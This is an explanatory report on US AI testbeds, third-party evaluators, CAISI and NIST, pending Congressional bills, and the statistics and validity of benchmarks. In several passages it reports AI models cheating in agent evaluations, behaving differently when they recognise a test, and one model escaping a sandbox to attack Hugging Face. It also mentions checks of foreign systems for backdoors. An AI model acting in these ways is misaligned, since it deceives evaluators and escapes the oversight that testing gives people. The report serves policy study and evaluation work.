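# Government-funded testbeds and third-party evaluators for AI systems

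## Who tests AI systems, and which laws deal with it

Government-funded testbeds and third-party evaluators are two ways to check what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do without relying on its developer's claims. A testbed is a physical or virtual facility equipped for rigorous, repeatable testing. A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation that assesses an AI system and is neither its developer nor the developer's affiliate. In the United States, a 2022 statute allows the federal government to build AI testbeds. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed bills that would require more testbeds, call for guidance for outside evaluators, or require the largest developers to give such evaluators access. None of those bills is known to have become law by December 2026. The federal government currently tests models that companies agree to provide and models that anyone can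 download.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could cause. Hacking is a useful example because the Trump administration chose it for its own voluntary tests of the most advanced American models. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that the administration had settled the details, though the White House official did not describe the metrics or how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so this report has to use an invented example.

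Suppose testers build a copy of a small company's computer network, cut it off from the internet and leave one known flaw in it. They give the model a command line and tell it to steal a particular file. They run the task 50 times from the same starting point, and the model gets the file in 15 runs, a success rate of 30 per cent. The sealed network is the testbed. The success rate is a metric, a defined quantity that expresses the result of an evaluation. A written procedure that fixes the time limit, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use would be a measurement standard. Without one, a second tester who allowed twice as long might score the same model at 60 per cent, and both figures would be correct.

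The 30 per cent still needs interpreting. The model may have found a spare copy of the file that a tester left behind by mistake, in which case the runs are weak evidence of hacking ability. This problem is common enough that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, has published a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. The rate alone also doesn't measure how much danger the model adds, because some people could have stolen the file without it. Testers call the difference between what people achieve with and without a model "uplift". CAISI has drafted a guide to measuring uplift, and NIST, its parent agency, is accepting public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

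*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies in them into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. For AI, the federal government does some of the testing and publishes some of its findings, but it has no binding national standard for models.

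AI companies do most of the testing themselves. A developer can examine unreleased versions of a model, look into its training data and repeat a test as often as it likes, while outsiders need permission to do any of this. But the developer also has a commercial interest in the results. Under President Biden, the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the Commerce Department and to follow its testing guidelines. In September 2026, President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact. ABC News reported that as of early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

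A government tester has no model to sell and can draw on classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, but it needs the company's agreement to see a model before release. CAISI gets that access by contract. Its most recent agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

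Third-party evaluators may be companies, charities or university groups. They also have no model of their own at stake, but they often depend on the developer for access to the system and sometimes for payment. Much of the debate over the bills is about how to reduce that dependence.

### NIST, CAISI and the National Laboratories

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US measurement agency, part of the Department of Commerce. Its scientists work out how to measure things, from electric current to the accuracy of face recognition software, and publish methods that industry is free to adopt. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot fine an AI company or keep a model off the market. CAISI and the older Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI programme, do most of NIST's AI work. NIST (2026) presented the two units together in a March update.

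CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 and placed within NIST. According to the wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, it started with a budget of $10 million, and its consortium of outside organisations had more than 280 members by December 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The centre still tests for dangerous capabilities. Its current list of tasks, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten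 national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the centre became CAISSI. The bill in Congress that would write the centre into law uses its 2025 name, CAISI, which remains more familiar.

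In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

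It has also become less clear who directs CAISI's staff. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, anonymously, that the government had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, though no one has produced an altered finding. Others expect the move to bring the centre more attention, and perhaps more money.

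The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on particular systems had stopped appearing. By early December, however, the centre was again issuing guidance on method, with the draft guide on uplift out for comment. This guidance does not replace the missing reports, from which the public would learn how a given model performed.

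No statute establishes the centre, so an administration can easily rename it and redirect its staff. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would change that by directing NIST to establish the centre within 90 days of enactment.

The Department of Energy has 17 National Laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, and Oak Ridge, which runs one of the world's fastest supercomputers. AI testers need the labs' computers, but they need the labs' ability to handle classified information even more. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, and testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon requires people who already know the right answer and a place where they can legally record it.

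Several bills would tie NIST to the Energy Department's laboratories. The Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* would have required the Commerce and Energy departments to sign an agreement giving NIST access to Energy's staff and facilities, with a classified testbed if necessary. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would give the lead to the Energy Department instead of NIST. It would create a testing programme inside the department and make it compulsory for developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computation.

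### How a bill becomes law

News reports often fail to distinguish between bills at very different stages. The earliest stage is the discussion draft, a text circulated for comment that has no number and no formal standing. House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026. The spaces for its purpose and committee are still blank.

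Introducing a bill means formally filing it in the House or the Senate. The bill then gets a number and goes to one or more committees. A single member can introduce a bill, so introduction is weak evidence of support.

The committee then decides whether to take up the bill, which it never does with most bills. If the committee takes it up, members amend the text at a session called a markup and vote on whether to report the bill, or send it to the full chamber. Support for reported bills can vary widely. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*, the committee reported an energy emergency bill by 50 votes to 0 and a bill on app stores by 26 to 23.

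A bill reported by a committee does not become law until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A bill can stall for months after one chamber passes it. On 13 January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as passed only by the Senate in August.

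Committee work alone can take a year. According to the legislative database LegiPlex, one House bill reached the Energy and Commerce Committee in March 2025. The subcommittee approved it by 16 votes to 12 in November, and the full committee by 26 to 24 in December. The formal report followed in April 2026. By then, almost thirteen months after reaching the committee, the bill was on the calendar of measures awaiting a House vote.

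Each Congress lasts two years, and bills not enacted by its end lapse. The TEST AI Act of 2023 lapsed this way, and its lead sponsor had to introduce a new bill in 2025. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not enacted by then will have to be reintroduced and go through committee again.

Presidents can act faster by executive order, but an order mainly instructs federal agencies. It cannot by itself create a general duty for companies to submit their models, which helps explain why the order Stanciuc mentions only asks developers to offer new models for review.

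### The statutes of 2020 and 2022

Two acts of Congress already deal with AI testing. One is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto. It organised federal AI research under an interagency committee and created a legal definition of AI that newer bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, still use. It also added a section to NIST's founding statute that directs the agency to support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the framework in January 2023.

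The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, added a subsection on testbeds to the same part of NIST's statute. It lets NIST's director set up testbeds, including virtual ones, with other agencies, companies and universities to support the development of robust and trustworthy AI. These testbeds can include facilities for studying how AI systems fail or come under attack.

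The subsection allows NIST to build testbeds but does not require it to, and developers can choose not to take part. The TEST AI Act of 2023 would have replaced the subsection with a provision that the director "shall" establish testbeds, in coordination with the secretary of energy. The bill's long title referred to improving a "requirement", although the existing subsection does not impose one. The bill would also have widened the testbeds' purpose to cover misuse of AI systems and the development of guardrails.

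NIST therefore needs no new law to build a testbed. One of its divisions is launching a programme that offers researchers a sequestered testbed (one closed off from outside access). However, NIST has no obligation to do this for AI at any particular scale, and it cannot compel developers to submit their models.

### The main bills in December 2026

The three older Senate bills leave that second gap open, and none is based on compulsory testing. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the TEST AI Act of 2025 as a plan for a joint testbed pilot by NIST and the Energy Department. The *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for checks on AI systems by developers or outsiders. The Future of AI Innovation Act would task CAISI with helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices.

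The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill of July 2026, would require large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, and it turns one part of the Great American AI Act draft into a formal bill. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two committees. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of the six sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a September markup and for new language on containing AI systems. The request followed an incident involving OpenAI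 and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No report of a markup has surfaced.

Senate proposals were still changing in the autumn. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that negotiators were debating a bill that would require AI companies to demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm. Ten days later Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported a measure with disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would enforce. This may be the proposed MONITOR Act. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unveiled a framework on catastrophic AI risks, covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The framework may correspond to the draft SAFE AI Act. The table marks both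 matches as uncertain.

For the three older Senate bills the record is firm only up to their introduction, so a later committee vote is possible.

| Instrument | Date | Sponsors | Purpose | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act of 2025 | 7 May 2025 | Luján, Blackburn, Durbin, Risch, Welch | AI testbed pilot by NIST and the Energy Department | Senate bill; no step known after introduction | MeriTalk |
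| VET AI Act (S. 2615) | 31 July 2025 | Hickenlooper, Capito | Voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks on AI systems | Senate Commerce Committee; no later step known | U.S. Senate |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | 26 February 2026 | Young, Cantwell, Blackburn, Hickenlooper | Statutory basis for CAISI; standards, metrics and testbeds | Senate Commerce Committee; no later step known | U.S. Senate |
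| Great American AI Act | 2 June 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Broad federal AI law, with a title on frontier AI | Discussion draft; one part became the FRONTIER Act | U.S. House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan, Houchin, Peters, Franklin, Subramanyam | Independent audits and transparency reports for large frontier developers | Two House committees; no later step known | LegiScan |
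| MONITOR Act (match uncertain) | Press report of 24 September 2026 | A group of senators | Disclosure duties under FTC enforcement | Proposal; formal stage unclear | Gold |
| SAFE AI Act draft (match uncertain) | 7 October 2026 | Cantwell | Framework for catastrophic AI risks | Proposal; no introduction known | Law360 |

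## Evaluation metrics and measurement standards

American laws on AI testing often use the word "trustworthy". It appears in the 2022 testbed subsection, and the U.S. Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act says a testbed should help people evaluate a technology's "trustworthiness". The bill defines testbeds, foundation models and watermarking, but not trustworthiness. Someone has to break the term down into things a tester can measure before anyone can test for it.

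### From a word to a number

Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot that answers staff questions using people's benefit records, but worries that it might reveal those records to the wrong person. The property to test is resistance to leaks. The agency loads the chatbot with fake records and has testers try 300 times to extract one. The metric is the share of attempts that succeed. The agency also needs a threshold, the highest share it will accept, such as one in 1,000, and a rule for what happens if the chatbot exceeds it.

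The choice of metric can greatly change the result. If one question makes a chatbot expose 50 records, a tester who counts successful attempts reports one leak, while a tester who counts exposed records reports 50. A measurement standard would specify which count to use. NIST says shared concepts and terms are essential for different evaluation methods to work together.

A standard can specify how to measure something without setting an acceptable level. Thermometers follow an agreed temperature scale, but someone with legal authority still has to decide how cold a shop must keep its milk, based on how ill people get from warm milk and what refrigeration costs. Similarly, a laboratory can measure how often a chatbot leaks records, but how many leaks are tolerable depends on what the records contain and how often human clerks leak them.

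### The metrics clauses in the bills

Section 101 of the Future of AI Innovation Act, as introduced on 26 February 2026, would give CAISI 17 functions, including coordinating or developing "metrics and methodologies for testing artificial intelligence systems". CAISI would catalogue the metrics and evaluation methods that industry and academia already use, test whether they work, and document tools that assess reliability, accuracy and robustness. The bill does not define these three terms. In ordinary technical use, accuracy is how often a system is right, reliability is how consistently it performs, and robustness is how well it performs on unusual or hostile inputs.

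Testing the existing metrics may be the most useful of these tasks. Researchers have published hundreds of benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule), and a company can advertise the ones on which its model looks best. This selective advertising would be harder if a public body checked which benchmarks are trustworthy.

Under the same section, NIST's director is to support "voluntary, consensus-based technical standards" for testing the components of AI systems. Companies, academics and officials negotiate the text of such standards, usually in a private standards organisation. The bill lists six optional subjects, including cloud infrastructure, training data, finished models and tests in which a person works alongside the system. A further clause rules out any new enforcement power for the director.

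Section 102, on testbeds, also has a "Metrics" clause, but these metrics would measure the testbed programme, not the AI systems in it. NIST's head and the energy secretary would assess how well the programme encourages partnerships and how it affects the use of AI in government and business. A programme could do well by those measures because more companies adopted AI, even if its tests were poor.

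The TEST AI Act has changed on this point. A substitute text for the 2023 bill, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2024*, asked only for metrics of the pilot programme's success, which it tied to NIST's access to Energy Department staff and facilities. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* makes measurement standards the purpose of the pilot. A working group of at most ten people, from the two departments, NIST, companies and universities, would write a strategy naming the standards it considers necessary. The list must include standards for:

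- reliability
- performance
- capability
- interpretability
- security, including a system's tendency to leak data
- privacy
- data bias
- "bounds for applicability and use cases"

The working group would also propose a blueprint for developing the standards, choose which systems they should apply to first, and identify metrics for judging the pilot itself.

The eight items differ in kind. A tester can express leaks as a rate, as in the chatbot example. Interpretability, or how well people can understand why a system produced an output, has no generally accepted unit. The last item is more like a statement of what the system is for and where it stops working. The bill doesn't explain how "performance" differs from "capability", though one plausible reading is that performance is what a system does in a given job and capability is the most it could do. The working group would have to resolve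 this.

Neither bill sets a passing threshold for any property. The computation limit in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act only determines who must undergo testing.

There are decent reasons to leave thresholds open. NIST has no power to enforce one, and a legal limit based on a bad metric would push companies to improve their scores instead of their products. But measurement alone doesn't require anyone to act, so a developer could measure a leak rate of 5 per cent by the approved method, publish it and go on selling. Government purchasing could partly solve this problem. The TEST AI Act's standards would cover systems that federal agencies use, so an agency could write its own threshold into a contract without waiting for Congress.

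### How much a score can prove

A threshold is only useful if the test is large enough to show which side of it a system falls on. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 200 questions correctly. The usual formula for the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it gives 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 5.5 percentage points. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the model's score on the whole pool plausibly lies between 74.5 and 85.5 per cent. (A range calculated this way will miss the true figure in about one sample in 20.)

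With 2,000 questions the margin falls to about 1.8 points. Ten times as many questions make the result only about three times as precise, because precision grows with the square root of the number of questions. The longer test can still be worthwhile. If an agency requires 75 per cent, it removes the doubt that the short test leaves about whether the model qualifies.

Comparing two models needs even more care. If a second model scores 84 per cent on a separate sample of 200 questions, the margin on the difference is about 7.5 points, so its four-point lead could easily be luck. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question usually narrows the margin. The hacking test in the previous section, with 15 successes in 50 runs, has a margin of almost 13 points either side of its 30 per cent success rate.

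In February 2026 CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory released AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises. The report distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula for these margins is valid for generalized accuracy. It gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the remaining uncertainty comes from a model answering the same question differently on different tries. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is too little evidence to conclude that they differ on similar questions.

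The team tested a generalized linear mixed model on data from 22 leading language models on three well-known benchmarks. Roughly, the method estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. It needs more assumptions than a plain average, but it gives narrower margins of error when those assumptions hold, and it can reveal differences that an average hides. For example, one group of models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models tended to get a given question either right every time or wrong every time. On the logic task, their answers to the same question varied more between attempts. That difference matters to a buyer who cares about reliability.

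Rare failures are even harder to measure. If all 300 attempts to extract a record from the chatbot fail, the observed leak rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A chatbot that leaked in 1 per cent of attempts would still have about a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99^300) of showing no leaks in 300 independent attempts. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test therefore rules out only leak rates above roughly 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 leaks in a million similar attempts.

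Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. To support the agency's limit of one leak in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 clean attempts, and for one in a million, about three million. The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. The agency would learn very little about one trick by testing 300 versions of another. If a law set a strict threshold without specifying how large the test must be, a system could pass a test too small to show whether it met the threshold.

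### Whether a test measures what it names

A large sample doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they can't observe intelligence or extraversion directly, and they use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. AI benchmarks have the same problem. GSM8K, a popular benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of school word problems, and the score is the share of final answers that match the key. A model whose training data included the problems could score well from memory.

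*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent check on this. It started with 46,114 articles published since 2018 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read what remained. That left 445 articles, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its creators concluded.

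About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, meaning that other definitions were possible or no clear one existed. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, which help readers judge whether a difference in scores could be due to chance.

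How testers choose questions also matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on old competition papers therefore won't predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers. About 39 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data was easiest to get.

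The study covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024, so it isn't evidence about the tests that CAISI or its British counterpart run. Some of its judgements were also hard to make. Two reviewers who read the same 46 articles had an agreement score of 0.52, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. This moderate agreement means the exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall findings, which are still bad enough to justify the clause in the Future of AI Innovation Act about testing existing metrics.

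People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use statistics to estimate the abilities behind that pattern. Researchers have applied the same methods to language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by one of the study's co-authors (Kearns, 2026), the "capability" these methods estimate is often little more than the size of the model. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from capability and fitted it to results from a public leaderboard. It predicted scores on tests not used to fit it better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size.

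This matters for the bills because a working group that defined a standard for "capability" by averaging benchmarks might end up with a laborious way to estimate how big a model is. Legislators who use computation as a cut-off already have an easier way to do that.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech, proposes that evaluation start with the claim someone wants to make, and first establish whether it concerns a criterion or a construct. Roughly, a criterion is an outcome a tester can check directly, and a construct is an abstract quality a tester has to infer. "This model took the file in 15 of 50 runs" is a claim about a criterion. "This model is dangerous in the hands of a hacker" is a claim about a construct and needs much more support, such as results on other networks and comparisons with what hackers manage alone. Most of the eight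 items in the TEST AI Act are constructs, so writing standards for them would involve a good deal of research before anyone drafted a procedure.

### What NIST and CAISI have published

NIST has not waited for either bill to try to establish common practice. Its most direct attempt is AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers tests in which software gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. The draft describes how to set an objective, choose benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results. It is voluntary and is written for technical staff at developers, organisations that use AI and third-party evaluators. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version is known.

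Scoring answers is often difficult. More than 80 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching for at least some answers, which can mark "twelve" wrong if the key has "12". The common alternative is to have another language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but testers then have to check that model's judgments too.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) shows that measuring a single term in a statute can take a lot of work. Its researchers had studied AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. They divided reliability into twelve metrics and applied them to 14 models in more than 500 runs. If each of the eight items in the TEST AI Act needed twelve metrics, the total would be 96. The researchers also pointed to a gap between benchmark results and performance in real use.

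NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) aims to test AI in conditions closer to real use. It combines experts' labels with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. It arranges the results as a tree, so an evaluator can start with an overall score and then examine the parts that produced it. NIST (2025) published a related document with a glossary of evaluation terms in November 2025. Testing of the kind ARIA does should have better construct validity than a quiz-style test, but people are slower and more expensive than software, and they disagree with one another.

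In August 2026 NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, on its TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that helps an organisation build an evaluation for its own purposes instead of relying on a one-size-fits-all test. NIST (2026) took comments until 6 October. The approach suits a hospital and a tax office that want different things from the same model, but it conflicts with the aim of a measurement standard. A shared method for building tests is easier to agree on than a shared test, but two organisations that follow it faithfully may build different tests and get results that can't be compared.

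NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, issued a best practice document for automated evaluations in July. It covers how to run a test properly, but not how to build one, how to interpret the results, or what to do in response to a given score. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents.

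### Benchmarks go out of date

A common objection is that benchmarks become outdated faster than public bodies can write standards. Models improve until nearly all of them score close to the maximum, and the test no longer separates a good model from a better one. Bean and colleagues noted in 2025 that standard benchmarks were quickly reaching this point. Test questions also get into training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability.

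The timetable in the TEST AI Act of 2025 gives the objection some force. The two departments would have 180 days to sign their agreement, the Commerce Department another 90 to appoint the working group, and the group a further year to write its strategy. If everyone used the full time, the strategy would come out about 21 months after enactment, and one that named particular benchmarks might be obsolete by then. NIST would have roughly three months left to build testbeds that follow the strategy, because the bill calls for them within two years.

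A standard doesn't need to name benchmarks. Rules about sample size, margins of error, repeated runs and honest reporting apply to next year's benchmark questions as well as this year's, and most of AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 consists of such rules. They will need revision too, particularly for agents, but probably less often than the questions.

Testers can also keep their questions secret, as NIST does in its new sequestered testbed, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST announced the voluntary programme in July 2026 to test models on data their developers have never seen. NIST (2026) promises common data, metrics and scoring for all participants. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside researchers can contribute new datasets, so NIST can replace questions that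 are no longer useful. The agency warned that results on so few datasets shouldn't be taken to predict performance across all real-world uses.

Keeping test questions secret deals with leaked answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes, which are a known problem with public benchmarks. A secret test can still become too easy. Replacing the questions prevents this, but then 80 per cent on the 2027 test may not mean the same as 80 per cent on the 2026 one. Examination boards handle this by repeating some questions from year to year and adjusting for difficulty, and the estimates of question difficulty in AI 800-3 could support something similar for AI. The need to replace questions is also a practical reason to keep thresholds out of statutes, because Congress would have to amend the law every time the test changed, whereas an agency could revise its guidance.

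Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Testers can respond with more realistic tests. Developers can measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour and publish the result with the model's scores, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

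## How bills would set up federal testbeds

Tests that use secret questions, sealed networks and repeated runs need testbeds. The 2022 statute already allows NIST to build them, so the bills would mainly add duties. Each bill would make one or two departments responsible for a testing programme. The bills differ on which department should lead and whether developers must take part.

### What counts as a testbed

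The U.S. Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, as introduced on 26 February 2026, has the fullest definition of a testbed. It defines one as "a facility or mechanism, virtual or otherwise", equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of tools and technologies, including AI systems. The testing must help people evaluate functionality, trustworthiness, usability and performance. The TEST AI Act of 2025 has a similar definition, but it lists security instead of trustworthiness and usability, and omits the words "virtual or otherwise". The Great American AI Act draft uses the word "testbed" without defining it.

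The definition of a testbed matters because an agency required to set up testbeds could claim that anything fitting the definition meets that requirement. Running something that falls outside the definition would not break the law.

A company that tests every new model for hacking skills on its own sealed cluster of computers might have a testbed under the bill's definition. The tests may be rigorous, its engineers can repeat them, and the definition does not require an independent tester. Only the word "transparent", which the bill does not define, might exclude the cluster. Most company clusters would fail if outsiders must be able to see how the tests work, but a well-run one would pass if testers need only keep a proper record of their methods. Section 102 of the same bill supports the second, broader reading, because it lets the government programme use private companies' testbeds. This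 would save money, but a government tester who borrows a developer's cluster also depends on the developer to have set it up properly.

The definition also doesn't require a testbed to contain the models it tests. A sandbox, or sealed environment, that a model can escape could still meet the legal definition by being rigorous, transparent and replicable. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. Senator Cantwell raised the incident at a hearing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

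A public benchmark website is clearly a virtual mechanism, but to count as a testbed it also has to be equipped to conduct tests. A site that only lists scores submitted by developers does not meet this requirement. A site that runs every model itself on fixed questions and publishes its code may fit the definition better than many laboratories do. Sites where visitors vote for the better of two answers are harder to classify, because the visitors and their questions change from week to week, so nobody can replicate the result exactly.

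NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which uses secret questions, resembles these sites. Only NIST can rerun its tests, but the evaluation would probably still count as a testbed. Section 102 would also let officials use any programme that existed the day before enactment, so NIST could present the evaluation as part of its compliance.

Testing on a classified network at a weapons laboratory can be rigorous, and people with the right clearance can replicate the results, but it isn't transparent to anyone else. Section 102 mentions "classified testbeds," so "transparent" can't mean open to the public there. The 2024 predecessor to the TEST AI Act of 2025 expressly provided for a classified testbed and required only "rigorous and replicable" testing. The 2025 text added "transparent" and dropped the classified testbed, so a lawyer could argue that a classified network no longer qualifies. It is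 unclear whether the sponsors intended this.

### The TEST AI Act, from 2023 to 2025

Senator Ben Ray Luján has put forward three versions of the TEST AI Act, and their purpose has changed a good deal.

| | 2023 bill | 2024 substitute | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | NIST, coordinating with the Energy Department and others | NIST and the Energy Department jointly | NIST, coordinating with the Energy Department |
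| Form | Permanent duty in NIST's statute | Pilot due within a year of enactment, ending after seven | Pilot with no end date |
| Systems covered | AI systems generally, including commercial ones | Mainly those that federal agencies use or are considering | Those that federal agencies use |
| Main purpose | Guardrails, misuse and failures | Attack testing and security flaws | Measurement standards |
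| Classified testbed | If necessary | If necessary | No provision |
| NIST's 2022 testbed subsection | Replaced | Repealed | Unchanged |
| Reports to Congress | None | Within three years of the start, then yearly | Within 180 days of the first demonstration |

The U.S. Senate's 2023 text went furthest towards regulation. It would have given federal agencies access to Energy Department resources to help them oversee commercial uses of AI. It also provided for annual assessments of how people might misuse AI systems. But it set no deadlines, so a reluctant NIST director could have moved slowly without breaking the law.

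Luján and Senator John Thune prepared the 2024 U.S. Senate substitute, which turned the permanent duty into a pilot. The two agencies would test the "feasibility and advisability" of testbeds for red-teaming and blue-teaming. Red-teaming is a structured attack on a system to find out how it fails. Blue-teaming is an independent review of a system's security that recommends repairs. The substitute emphasized flaws that could endanger critical infrastructure or national security, which it defined as protection from foreign aggression, expressly excluding the general welfare. A flaw that let a hostile state shut down a power grid would clearly qualify, but one that made an agency's software deny people benefits probably wouldn't. The pilot could still have examined the benefits flaw under its wider aim of making agencies' systems reliable.

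The 2024 text would also have repealed the 2022 subsection that lets NIST build AI testbeds, and then ended the pilot seven years after enactment. Unless Congress acted again, NIST would have been left with less explicit authority than it has now.

The U.S. Senate's 2025 bill drops the repeal and works in this order:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the commerce and energy secretaries sign a memorandum that gives NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's staff, facilities and other resources. The energy secretary decides how much access is necessary, and the two secretaries review the arrangement every two years.
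2. Within 90 days of the signing, the commerce secretary sets up the working group on measurement standards. Its government members choose the members from companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran can't serve.
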